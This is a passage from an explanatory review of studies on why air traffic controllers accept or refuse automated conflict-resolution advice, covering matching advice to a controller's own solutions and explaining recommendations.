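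Workload may have stayed the same partly because bad suggestions used up the time that good ones saved. In US airspace, eastbound aircraft normally cruise at odd-numbered levels and westbound aircraft at even-numbered ones. The aid did not apply this rule and sometimes ranked a wrong-way altitude first. In one recorded case, a controller opened the menu, rejected the suggestion after 13.5 seconds and sent a different altitude 18.6 seconds later. Hah and colleagues estimate that a correct suggestion would have saved about 20 seconds. Assuming the controller would also have needed 18.6 seconds to choose an altitude without a suggestion, spending 13.5 seconds checking each one would save time only if he accepted more than 73 per cent of them.

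Insufficient training may be another reason. All twelve controllers said they had received too little, and their workload ratings fell faster from day to day with the advisories than without them. Hah and colleagues expected that the advisories would have reduced workload if the experiment had run longer.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The NASA and FAA findings differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. NASA's controllers accepted only 46 per cent of the advice, but they liked their aid, as the FAA's controllers did. The FAA's controllers may also have refused many suggestions, but Hah and colleagues had not analysed what they did with the resolutions in the menus, so there is no FAA acceptance rate to compare with NASA's. It is also unclear whether the FAA's controllers acted earlier because they followed the advice or because the menus drew their attention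 to conflicts.

The format of the advice also affects how often it is refused. Someone who dislikes the first item on a ranked menu can take the third and still be using the aid, but when the aid offers a single trajectory, the same preference counts as a refusal. NASA's aid also let controllers specify the kind of resolution they wanted before it proposed one, which should have raised acceptance. They still refused more than half of its proposals, which suggests that they could not express everything they cared about in two or three clicks.

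The unchanged flying distance is harder to interpret. The aid's routes may have been no shorter than the controllers' own, or the controllers may have seldom used them. It would have helped to know how often the controllers accepted the aid's routes and how the lengths of the two sets of routes compared.

### Other reasons for refusing

Controllers have good reason to ignore advice when the alert behind it is false. The best evidence comes from the most automated part of NASA's 2012 simulation, in which traffic was twice as heavy as normal and the software detected conflicts and sent resolutions to aircraft by itself. Controllers could block it from sending anything to a particular aircraft, and *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition*, by Hunt, Homola and colleagues, examines when they did so. Two of the five controllers accounted for 40 of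 the 51 conflicts in which someone blocked the software. In 19 of those 40, the controller judged the alert to be false and waited for it to disappear. Many of these alerts involved one level aircraft and one that was climbing or descending, where a small error in the predicted rate of climb can make the software predict a conflict that will not happen.

An aid's errors may also make people doubt its later advice even when that advice is sound, a reaction related to what psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, 2011) cites a simulation with unmanned aircraft in which trust in a decision aid fell sharply as it became less accurate and users noticed its mistakes. The steady use of NASA's auto-resolver shows that people can refuse an aid's advice without abandoning the aid, although a resolution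 that a controller dislikes is not necessarily an error.

Advice can also arrive too late. If controllers resolve half of their conflicts within 30 seconds, an aid that takes longer will often give its advice after they have begun carrying out their own plan. Late advice also leaves less time to recover if it fails. In the two sectors with the most blocking, about 66 per cent of the conflicts in which controllers blocked the software had six minutes or less to run, against 42 per cent of the conflicts they handled without blocking it. Hunt and colleagues think lack of time for a backup plan may be part of the reason. But false alerts also become easier to recognise as aircraft get closer, so the timing alone does not show that controllers were worried about running out of time.

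Controllers sometimes have information the software lacks. In one of NASA's cases, a controller had already changed an aircraft's path, but the pilot was still carrying out the instruction when the conflict alert came back. The controller blocked the software to stop it from sending a second, different instruction. The rule about odd and even altitudes is similar, but a programmer could easily add that rule, while unwritten knowledge is harder to add. Surakitbanharn and colleagues asked controllers about the knowledge they use around hazardous weather, when workload is especially high.

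Controllers also keep their own safety margins. The FAA's controllers disliked resolutions, even valid ones, that turned one aircraft in front of another, and preferred to turn it behind. Hah and colleagues suggest that people may judge an aircraft's position along its path less accurately than its position to either side, and note that the software's predictions have the same weakness. They also connect the preference with a wider habit of arranging traffic so that it stays safe for several minutes if the controller's attention is elsewhere. An algorithm that treats every path with 5 miles of separation as equally safe omits this protection against distraction. The controllers who blocked NASA's software similarly wanted to avoid a series of turns in crowded airspace.

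### Who makes the decision

Responsibility is a plausible reason for refusal, since a controller who accepts advice may have to answer for a turn they cannot explain. The evidence is mostly about attitudes. In *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, a doctoral thesis at the University of New South Wales, Bekier found that, on a scale from no automation to full automation, controllers stop being willing to accept it when the system takes decision-making away from them. He called this the tipping point. Trust and job satisfaction, the usual explanations, accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in willingness. In a later experiment, people who were not controllers had the same tipping point.

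Controllers may turn down advice partly because they enjoy making these decisions themselves. Bekier and colleagues interviewed 20 controllers at a central European provider, who often named radar work, including conflict detection and resolution, as the most motivating part of the job. Their most common complaint was having no traffic. They wanted automation to take over dull and standard tasks and leave them the interesting ones. All 20 also said that automation could not do their core tasks better than a person, although the researchers concede that the question was leading. Boredom also appeared in the NASA simulation. When the software flagged a conflict, one controller said, "Oh, got something to do!" and blocked the software from dealing with it.

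NASA's controllers kept the final decision throughout the auto-resolver runs and still refused 54 per cent of the proposals, so a tipping point at decision-making does not by itself explain why controllers refuse a particular resolution. But unexplained advice may fall close to that point in practice, because controllers who accept a recommendation they cannot check are letting the software decide. They can keep the decision only by refusing the recommendation or solving the problem themselves.

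The level of automation people will accept can also change with experience. In *Altering users' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017), 40 people trained on a computer-based air traffic control program, then did one exercise with automated help and one without. After working with the automation, they were less willing to accept higher levels of it. This suggests that familiarity alone may not overcome resistance, though a short exercise might not show how people would feel after months of use.

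### Losing the picture

Controllers use "the picture" to mean an up-to-date understanding of where the aircraft are and what they will do next. If software finds the conflicts, a controller may lose the picture and then be unable to judge the software's advice. One FAA controller complained that relying on the aid damaged their habit of scanning the screen.

Mercer, Gabets and colleagues tested an extreme form of this idea. In one condition, the radar display hid all traffic until the software detected a conflict. In the other, controllers watched the traffic and found the conflicts themselves. Every few minutes, the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about the traffic. Controllers whose display had hidden the traffic took about 7.1 seconds to answer correctly, compared with 6.1 seconds for those who had watched throughout. Their accuracy was not significantly lower, and they resolved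 conflicts no more slowly. Controllers' loss of their picture of the traffic therefore seems a weaker explanation for refusal than the others, at least over an hour's work. However, the controllers were devising their own resolutions, and judging someone else's might require a fuller picture.

### When is a refusal correct?

Some refusals are clearly right. In three of NASA's sectors, none of the conflicts ended in a loss of separation when controllers blocked the software's turns and waited, so those turns would have been unnecessary. Hunt and colleagues do not report these outcomes for the two sectors where controllers blocked the software most. Controllers are also right to refuse a wrong-way altitude if an ordinary one is available.

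For most of the 140 refused resolutions, it is impossible to tell whether refusing was a mistake. The algorithm had predicted that all of them would be free of conflict, but a safe resolution can still be worse than the controller's alternative. If the aid proposes turning a colleague's aircraft when a small descent by the controller's own aircraft would work equally well, refusing saves a phone call. Refusing may be a mistake, however, if the controller's alternative adds five minutes to a flight.

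Controllers can also have good reason to refuse advice from an aid that is nearly always right. Suppose a controller cannot check the advice and must either accept it blindly or spend 50 seconds solving the conflict. Suppose also that a bad advisory does as much harm, on average, as losing an hour of the controller's time. Accepting blindly is worthwhile only if fewer than one advisory in 72 is bad, because 50 seconds is one seventy-second of an hour. With an aid that is right 98 per cent of the time, the controller should solve the conflict alone, even though 98 of every 100 rejected advisories would be sound. This assumes that controllers never make mistakes. If their solutions go wrong as often as the aid's, blind acceptance saves time at no extra risk.

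To find out which refusals are correct, researchers would have to replay the same traffic twice, once with the advisory and once with what the controller did instead, and compare separation, distance flown and the number of instructions. The replays would need realistic errors in wind and pilot response, because a margin that looks wasteful in perfect conditions may be needed to keep the aircraft apart in others. Researchers would also have to include some bad advisories on purpose, so that they could distinguish a controller who judges advisories well from one who accepts everything.

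If researchers also recorded the controller's own plan before the advice appeared, they could separate controllers who rejected the advice after checking it from those who had already decided on something else. Timing the check would give a value for V. Finally, researchers would need to know how often controllers refuse advice for no stable reason. In an experiment called MUFASA, controllers turned down 61 of 256 advisories that replayed their own earlier solutions, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page. Even a perfect copy of a controller's reasoning would therefore not eliminate refusals.

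## Do controllers accept advice that matches their own solution?

Many of the refusals in NASA's simulation came from controllers who wanted a different solution. An aid that proposed what the controller would have done anyway might avoid most of them. Westin calls this strategic conformance, the degree to which a system's solution and apparent reasoning match the person's own. The reasoning is only apparent because the controller sees the solution and has to infer the reasoning behind it. If a controller would have turned B left to pass behind A, and the aid proposes the same turn, the controller will probably assume that the turn is for the same purpose, whether or not it is.

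Earlier designers had tried to match controllers as a group. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, built the Controller Resolution Assistant, which used a library of controllers' strategies to list several resolutions for each conflict. In small trials, experienced controllers mostly liked it, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred, and some doubted that the proposals would work. Preferences also varied by place, with controllers in Lisbon tending to turn aircraft and those in Malmö tending to change their altitude. Westin and his co-workers wanted to know whether matching each individual would work better. They had no software that could imitate one controller, so they used recordings.

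### The MUFASA experiment

MUFASA was a research project within SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) describes its main experiment, which took four weeks and involved the sixteen Shannon controllers. In the first week, the controllers worked through sixteen short scenarios by hand, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft.

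The researchers used only four distinct scenarios. They rotated each one to make four versions and renamed the points where aircraft entered and left the sector. Traffic that came from the west in one version might come from the north in another, but the geometry of the conflict stayed the same. Other aircraft distracted the controllers from the planned conflict, and a running score encouraged them to attend to the whole sector.

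The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. In the last week, the controllers returned and worked through the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's, which also resolved the conflict but moved a different aircraft, turned it the other way or used a different kind of change. The controllers said afterwards they had not recognised their own solutions.

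The experiment varied three things, each with two settings (a 2×2×2 design). The advice was the controller's own solution or a colleague's, the traffic was complex (8 to 14 aircraft in the sector) or simple (3 to 8), and the aid worked by consent or by exception. Every controller experienced both settings of each, in a varied order. Westin pooled the consent and exception results, so the analysis compares four combinations of advice and traffic. Each controller received 32 advisories, 512 in total.

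The simulator ran at four times normal speed, so the fifteen seconds controllers had to respond covered a minute of flight. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

### What the controllers accepted

The controllers accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or 65.8 per cent.

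| Condition | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Complex traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Simple traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

On average, controllers accepted 12 of 16 replays of their own solutions and 9 of 16 replays of a colleague's. If matching made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in 200. Controllers also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings. But complex traffic, which does not improve the advice, raised acceptance almost as much as matching did.

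Controllers rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256, according to the main results in Westin's thesis. TU Delft's project page lists 61 rejections (23.8 per cent), but only 64 is consistent with the total of 337 acceptances.

Matching saves time mainly by preventing refusals. In the earlier model of checking costs, the average time with an aid is V + (1 − p)S. If S, the time a controller needs to solve a conflict alone, is again 50 seconds, and V is the response time in the table, the average is 17.4 seconds with the controller's own solutions and 27.6 seconds with a colleague's. Of the 10.2 seconds saved, 9.2 come from fewer refusals and only one from the quicker response. These figures are rough because the 50 seconds came from a different kind of simulation.

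### Why would controllers refuse their own solutions?

Controllers may judge advice more harshly when they think it comes from a machine. In an earlier experiment that helped inspire MUFASA, Fuld and colleagues showed operators disguised replays of their own work. The operators were more willing to blame the automation than themselves for faults, although the faults were their own.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this idea with five experienced Swedish controllers. Before one set of scenarios, they told the controllers that an air traffic controller had made the advisories, and before the other, that automation had. The window with the accept button also named the source. Under each label, every controller received one replay of their own solution and one of a colleague's.

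The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories and refused one, which was a controller's own solution labelled as automation. When asked to compare the two sources, three of the five controllers slightly favoured the human and two were neutral. The human source scored best on how closely its solutions resembled the controllers' own, even though the solutions were the same under both labels.

The controllers refused so little advice that the study could not detect a modest prejudice against machines. The results are evidence against a strong one, since the controllers accepted nine of the ten advisories with the automation label. Two of the five controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The controllers may also have had no plan of their own when the advice appeared, because it came 20 seconds into each scenario and they had waited 53 seconds on average before acting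 when they worked by hand.

Another possibility is that controllers do not always want the same solution. To test this, researchers must decide what counts as the same. If a controller turns aircraft B left on Monday and aircraft A left on Tuesday, the instructions go to different aircraft, but B passes behind A both times.

In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) examined how the five Swedish controllers and nine trainees had solved one disguised conflict four times by hand. The two aircraft were flying at the same speed and were equally far from the crossing point, so neither was the obvious one to move. Eight of the fourteen participants were consistent about which aircraft passed behind, but eight also moved each aircraft twice. One participant always put the same aircraft behind, twice by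 turning it and twice by turning the other.

Timing varied too. Eight participants always acted within the same 15-second window, but the other six had spreads of 22 to 35 seconds. An aid could therefore propose a controller's favourite solution at the wrong time.

Westin also drew on the manual solutions from Shannon to conclude that controllers keep to a broad strategy but vary the details. In one scenario, the sixteen controllers produced 32 different combinations of aircraft, type of change and direction in 63 attempts. Only one controller was consistent in all three.

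This inconsistency could explain the refusals without any prejudice against machines. Suppose a controller has two ways to solve a conflict and prefers one of them three times in four. If an aid replays one of the controller's past solutions at random, it will match what the controller wants now with a probability of:

(0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.625

The replay would then be the wrong solution 37.5 per cent of the time, more often than the Shannon controllers refused. They probably accepted some solutions they would not have chosen that day, as satisficers would. They had also been practising since the first week and may have come to dislike some of their early attempts.

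### Personal style or popular solution?

The evidence that controllers have consistent personal strategies is weaker than Westin's conclusion suggests. He counted a controller as consistent if at least three of four solutions matched. With only two possibilities, such as which aircraft passes ahead, someone choosing by coin toss would meet this standard 62.5 per cent of the time. If most controllers favour the same solution, even more will meet it by chance.

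Suppose that the controllers had no personal styles, and that each attempt put a particular aircraft ahead with the same probability p, whoever was making it. The chance that at least three of four attempts match is then:

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁴ + 4(1 − p)³p

The table compares the predicted number of consistent controllers with the number Westin found. In the prediction, p is the share of all recorded solutions that put the more popular aircraft ahead.

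| Shannon scenario | Solutions with the popular aircraft ahead | Consistent controllers, of 16 | Expected without personal styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 15 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 63% | 7 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 77% | 13 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 94% | 16 | 15.7 |

The controllers were no more consistent than people drawing at random from a shared set of habits. Another measure hints at personal style. In scenario 3, seven controllers consistently sent the aircraft they moved in front of the other, and five consistently sent it behind. This total of twelve is slightly above the ten or so expected by chance, but sixteen people with four attempts each are too few to show whether controllers have personal styles.

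If controllers share most of their preferences, the main MUFASA result has another possible explanation. A controller's own solution will usually be a popular one, and a colleague's contrasting solution will usually be less popular. Imagine that 80 per cent of controllers would turn B and the rest would turn A. Imagine also that everyone, whatever they would do themselves, accepts advice to turn B 80 per cent of the time and advice to turn A 50 per cent of the time. The acceptance rates are then:

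Own solution: (0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 74%

Contrasting solution: (0.2 × 80%) + (0.8 × 50%) = 56%

These invented numbers nearly match the real result, although nobody in the example favours their own solution. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the Shannon conflicts made some solutions better than others. The real solutions were also more varied than those in the example, so popularity may explain only part of the gap. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by showing each solution equally often to the controller who devised it and to one who chose differently. The evenly balanced conflict in the Swedish study largely avoids the problem, but those controllers accepted almost everything.

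### Cruise control modelled on drivers

Car makers face a similar problem with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, proposed using human drivers as the template. Their model treats a driver as a satisficer who carries on as before while:

A ≥ b × L

A measures how acceptable the rate of closing on the car ahead is. L measures how unacceptable the gap is, in seconds of travel, and b is a constant fitted to the data. The driver brakes when the inequality no longer holds.

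Goodrich and Boer estimated A and L by putting people in a driving simulator with ordinary cruise control set to 72 kilometres an hour and having other cars cut in front of them. The model correctly classified more than 85 per cent of the sampled moments as braking or not braking. When professional drivers faced a similar situation on a test track, the model produced one false alarm and did not miss any braking.

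Goodrich and Boer also fitted cars with two simple automatic controllers and compared them with the professional drivers. The professionals first matched the speed of the car ahead, then settled at a comfortable distance. Test drivers found the automation unacceptable when it braked hard although the two cars were travelling at nearly the same speed. They also disliked it when it braked, coasted and braked again. This supports the idea that people dislike automation that departs from skilled driving, but hard or jerky braking is unpleasant however a person drives. A stronger test would have compared these controllers with one that copied the professionals.

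The design was modelled on drivers in general, but the track data also showed individual differences. Two drivers followed the car ahead at different distances, and each kept roughly the same distance across trials. A car maker can accommodate this with a single setting, but a controller's style, if there is one, involves which aircraft to move, how and when, and it may change with the geometry of the conflict.

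### Learning one controller's style

A working version of the MUFASA aid would need to propose the solution a controller would prefer to a conflict the controller had never seen. Westin considers the most important unsolved technical problem to be how to extract a person's style. He points to recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from their past choices and those of similar users.

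Researchers have also applied machine learning to air traffic without necessarily trying to copy individual controllers. *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) aims to learn how to generate workable flight paths in dense traffic, instead of designing a system by hand to eliminate conflicts. A system could do this well without learning how one controller differs from another. The later MAHALO project did try to build models of individual controllers.

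Collecting enough examples would be difficult. By a standard statistical calculation, a researcher would need about 30 examples of the same kind of conflict to reliably tell a controller who puts one aircraft ahead 75 per cent of the time from one with no preference. MUFASA had four per conflict. A working controller might take a long time to meet 30 comparable conflicts, and their habits could change in the meantime.

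Personal aids could also make teamwork harder. Controllers often work in pairs and hand over traffic, so they need to know what to expect from each other. If each person's aid favours different solutions, a controller taking over a sector may inherit a plan that their own aid would not have proposed. Westin notes that some workplaces may prefer to train people towards a common style.

### When familiar advice is wrong

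Every advisory in MUFASA resolved its conflict, so the experiment measured controllers' preferences among safe solutions. It could not show whether controllers are less likely to notice an error when a solution looks familiar. Nobody knows whether acceptance rates would be the same for unsafe advice, but if they were, controllers would accept 75% of unsafe advisories that resembled their own solutions and 56.6% of those that resembled a colleague's.

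Kirwan and Flynn, who worked on Eurocontrol's assistant, listed arguments on both sides. Controllers might notice faults more easily in an aid that normally behaves as they do, because odd advice would stand out. But an aid that copies controllers will also copy their mistakes. Suppose a controller habitually turns aircraft left in conflicts like the one between A and B, and tends to overlook traffic approaching from the north. An aid trained on that controller's decisions could propose a left turn into the path of a third aircraft from the north, and the controller would be likely to miss that aircraft too.

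Goodrich and Boer hoped that matching would help people recognise when automation had reached its limits. Their cruise control would handle ordinary following and leave emergency braking to the driver, who already knows when ordinary following is no longer enough. They cite a simulator study of a system that could also do some of the braking, in which most drivers waited for a warning before intervening. In *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2000) also say that designers should avoid giving drivers unrealistically high trust in a system. An aid that gains acceptance by resembling its user could create such trust, because the resemblance does not show whether the aid's data are correct.

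The experiment also left out much of a controller's normal work. All the aircraft stayed at one level, so controllers couldn't use the vertical solutions they often prefer. The solutions MUFASA replayed as their own were therefore the best they could do with heading and speed, and sometimes perhaps a second choice. The Shannon group was also fairly inexperienced, with an average of two and a half years in the job. Three were still finishing their training and one worked in a control tower. Controllers with twenty years' experience might have more settled preferences, which would make their solutions easier to match but might also make them less willing to accept different ones.

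## Does explaining a recommendation help?

In MUFASA, controllers rejected a quarter of the advisories that replayed their own solutions, so matching a controller's solution is not enough to ensure acceptance. An aid that predicts further ahead than its user will also recommend some unfamiliar turns. Designers have therefore tried adding reasons to the recommendations. For example, if an aid recommends that aircraft A turn 15 degrees left when 10 degrees would clear aircraft B, a line of text could explain that a third aircraft, C, is in the way of the smaller turn.

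### Three aims of an explanation

An explanation might make a controller more likely to accept a recommended turn, help the controller understand why the aid chose it, or help the controller decide correctly whether to accept it. It can do one of these without the others, though researchers often hope for all three. A message that the turn "is optimised for safety" may raise acceptance without helping the controller understand the choice. A controller who learns that the aid always aims for 10 miles of separation understands it better, and may accept less of its advice as a result.

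Higher acceptance can also look like better judgement. Imagine 100 advisories, of which 80 are sound. Without explanations, a controller accepts 60 of the sound ones and 10 of the 20 bad ones, which makes 70 correct decisions (60 acceptances and 10 refusals). Now add an explanation that raises acceptance by 10 percentage points for all advice, good or bad. The controller accepts 68 sound advisories and 12 bad ones, and makes 76 correct decisions. If q is the share of advice that is sound and d is the rise in acceptance, the share of correct decisions changes by:

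qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d

This is positive whenever more than half the advice is sound. But the controller has become no better at telling good advice from bad, and has accepted two more bad advisories. Experiments with air traffic controllers have seldom included the bad advice needed to reveal this problem, so they mostly provide evidence about acceptance and understanding.

### The MAHALO experiment

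MAHALO, a European project that followed MUFASA, tested matching and explanation together. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed results from 32, because the data from the other two contained errors. The 18 Italians had an average of 21 years' experience and the 14 Swedes 16.5, far more than the Shannon controllers in MUFASA.

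In the first session, each controller resolved 36 conflicts by hand. These were six scenarios shown six times each, disguised each time. The two aircraft in each conflict were at the same altitude and on course to reach the same point at the same time, so that the geometry would not favour one solution. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks, detected conflicts and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. They saw two of the earlier scenarios nine times each, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays.

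Personal advice followed the controller's own past solutions, and group advice followed those of the participants as a whole. Optimised advice came from a program that had learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. The program did not take controllers' preferences into account. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of the aircraft's possible headings and speeds, with the unsafe ones in red. The third added text describing the solution and its target separation.

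Controllers could accept the advice as it stood, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. The Swedes could also reject the advice outright.

The display had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding and workload. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, controllers tended to respond somewhat less favourably when they had more information. One reason may be that their understanding had little room to improve. The Swedes mostly rated their understanding of personal advice between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, even when they saw only the line.

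### Why might more information lower acceptance?

Westin and colleagues think the extra information showed controllers that the aid was using a different separation from the one they preferred. This could happen with aircraft A and B. A controller who prefers 7 miles of separation would turn A about 10 degrees, while an aid that targets 10.5 miles would turn it about 16.5 degrees. The two lines would look fairly similar on a radar screen. If the display also shows "10.5 miles", the controller can immediately see that the aid is using 50% more separation than they prefer.

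To test this idea, the researchers split each group of controllers in half by how close their usual separation was to the target of the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario with the text display, the half with closer preferences typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by about 2.6 miles. In the matching Swedish scenario, the typical changes were about 1.1 miles for the closer half and 3.2 miles for the other. In the other Italian scenario, the half with more distant preferences agreed more with the optimised advice than the closer half did when they saw only the line. They agreed less when they saw the text, though that reversal was not statistically significant.

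The pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak. Seven measures, three displays and four sets of results allow 84 comparisons between the halves, with only seven or nine people in each half. Eleven comparisons passed the usual test of significance, when about four would be expected to pass by chance. Six of the eleven involved the text display.

If Westin and colleagues are right, the text helped controllers notice a disagreement they might otherwise have missed, and lower acceptance would be a sign of better understanding. But the controllers did not necessarily make better decisions. Cutting the separation from 10.5 miles to 7 shortens the route but reduces the safety margin, and none of the seven measures scored the resulting flight paths.

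### Personal advice that was not very personal

The three kinds of advice did make a difference, but it varied from one scenario to the next.

| Simulation and crossing angle | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement | Separation sought by optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Personal and group | 6.6 miles |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No clear difference | No clear difference | 7.7 miles |
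| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | Group | 10.7 miles |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Optimised | 10.5 miles |

The optimised advice was almost a different treatment in each country. In Italy, it came 20 seconds into the scenario and recommended a small turn, while in Sweden it came after more than 90 seconds and was designed to produce a much wider separation. The Swedes may have disliked it as much for coming late or using large margins as for not matching their habits.

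The personal advice was also weak. The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, but they had too little data for it to work reliably, so they based the advice on patterns in each controller's six attempts at a conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they left. In the first Italian scenario, with the plain display, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solutions than the optimised advice was. Because some of the personal advice did not match controllers' own solutions, MAHALO is a poor test of whether they prefer advice that does.

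More data might help. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes later work by Guleria and colleagues, who recorded more than 570 conflicts to model just two controllers. The models could predict only heading changes.

The project's guidelines are stated more confidently than these results justify. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude that highly personalised advice with little explanation was the most beneficial. They recommend explaining advice mainly when the controller and the aid disagree, and giving only the intended separation when time is short, which would save controllers a good deal of reading. But what the guidelines call "the right thing" was largely what the controller preferred, and the experiment did not vary whether the advice was safe. If controllers see explanations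 only after a disagreement, they will not see them when advice looks familiar but is wrong.

### Displays that show more

An earlier Swedish experiment had separated understanding from acceptance. Westin and colleagues gave four advisories each to nine trainees who were just starting on-the-job training. Half the advisories appeared on a display that marked unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and half on a richer display that marked them at every available speed. The richer display drew the unsafe headings as triangles, whose shape also hinted at where the other aircraft was. Trainees could get the same information from the simpler display, but only by scrolling through the speeds one at a time.

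The trainees preferred the richer display and said it made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand, although they found it more cluttered. They accepted 26 of the 36 advisories, with no difference between the displays. With only 18 advisories on each, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 30 percentage points. Westin and colleagues also note that neither display explained why the aid had suggested one solution instead of another. The triangles gave a better view of the traffic, which helps in checking whether a turn is safe but not in finding out why the aid preferred it.

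ARTIMATION, another European project, did try to show how an algorithm had reached its answer. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 people. About half were experienced controllers, most of whom had become instructors, and the rest were students about to start work. Each watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use. One display showed only the proposal. A second added a heat map of the good and bad paths the algorithm had explored. A third was a storyboard showing the steps of the solution, a less efficient alternative and the latest point at which the controller could act.

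| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Proposal only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
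| I would like to use this tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The added material made the solution harder to read and barely changed people's sense of why it was chosen. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary. However, even their plainest display showed the smallest distance between the aircraft and listed the instructions in order. The heat map and storyboard were therefore compared with a display that already gave controllers much of what they need to check a solution.

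### Controllers watch Hawk and Falcon

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers thought aloud as they watched two software agents handle simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans no further than its next instruction. The other, Falcon, works out efficient plans for several aircraft together.

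When controllers selected an aircraft, the display highlighted the others that limited what the selected aircraft could safely do. Procter and colleagues chose this design because controllers already think about traffic this way. The display also listed recent instructions and drew Falcon's plans.

The highlights let controllers find faults in the agents' reasons. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that the difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by a mile every five minutes, and that the slower aircraft had never mattered. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, which they called "over controlling". The controllers did not claim in either case that Hawk had put aircraft in danger. They were judging it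 as they would judge a colleague, so an agent could fall short even if it was safe and easy to follow.

Controllers liked having Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to read. One said there was "a lot to interpret". This difficulty may be hard to avoid when an agent plans for many aircraft at once, because the reason for turning one aircraft may be a second aircraft's plan, which depends on a third's. Hawk made simpler decisions, so its reasons were also simpler.

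Trust also depended on what the agents did over time. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency does not guarantee trust but helps people decide whether to give it. Their findings are preliminary. The researchers did not compare the displays with a version without highlights, and the controllers did not have to make decisions while traffic was building up.

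A third Bluebird agent, Mallard, is meant to have reasons short enough to follow. It works through a ranked list of standard strategies, tests each in simulation and takes the first that gives a safe plan for the whole sector, an approach called satisficing (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*). This leaves a record that a controller can replay, which Kent and colleagues propose showing during training and review. In live work, controllers would see only the planned paths, the instructions ready to send and any alerts, and could ask for the reasons. UK controllers who walked through examples found the logic familiar, but nobody has yet measured whether either display helps.

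### When do controllers want reasons?

Controllers seem to want explanations most when they are not busy. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined an aid proposing a resolution in a busy sector and considered eleven reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight wanted one for writing a report afterwards, and seven for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the aid or to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less interested when the advice matched their own assessment.

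These are opinions about an imaginary system, but they fit the fact that explanations take time to read. Under the checking-cost model, an explanation saves time only if reading it takes less time than it removes from the check. ARTIMATION's participants had up to a minute to study the display, whereas MUFASA's controllers usually answered in five or six seconds. Zou reaches a similar conclusion about drone traffic in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*. Showing operators how an algorithm plans can improve their understanding, but time pressure and workload limit its use, and operators may need it less as they gain expertise.

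### Explanations that persuade

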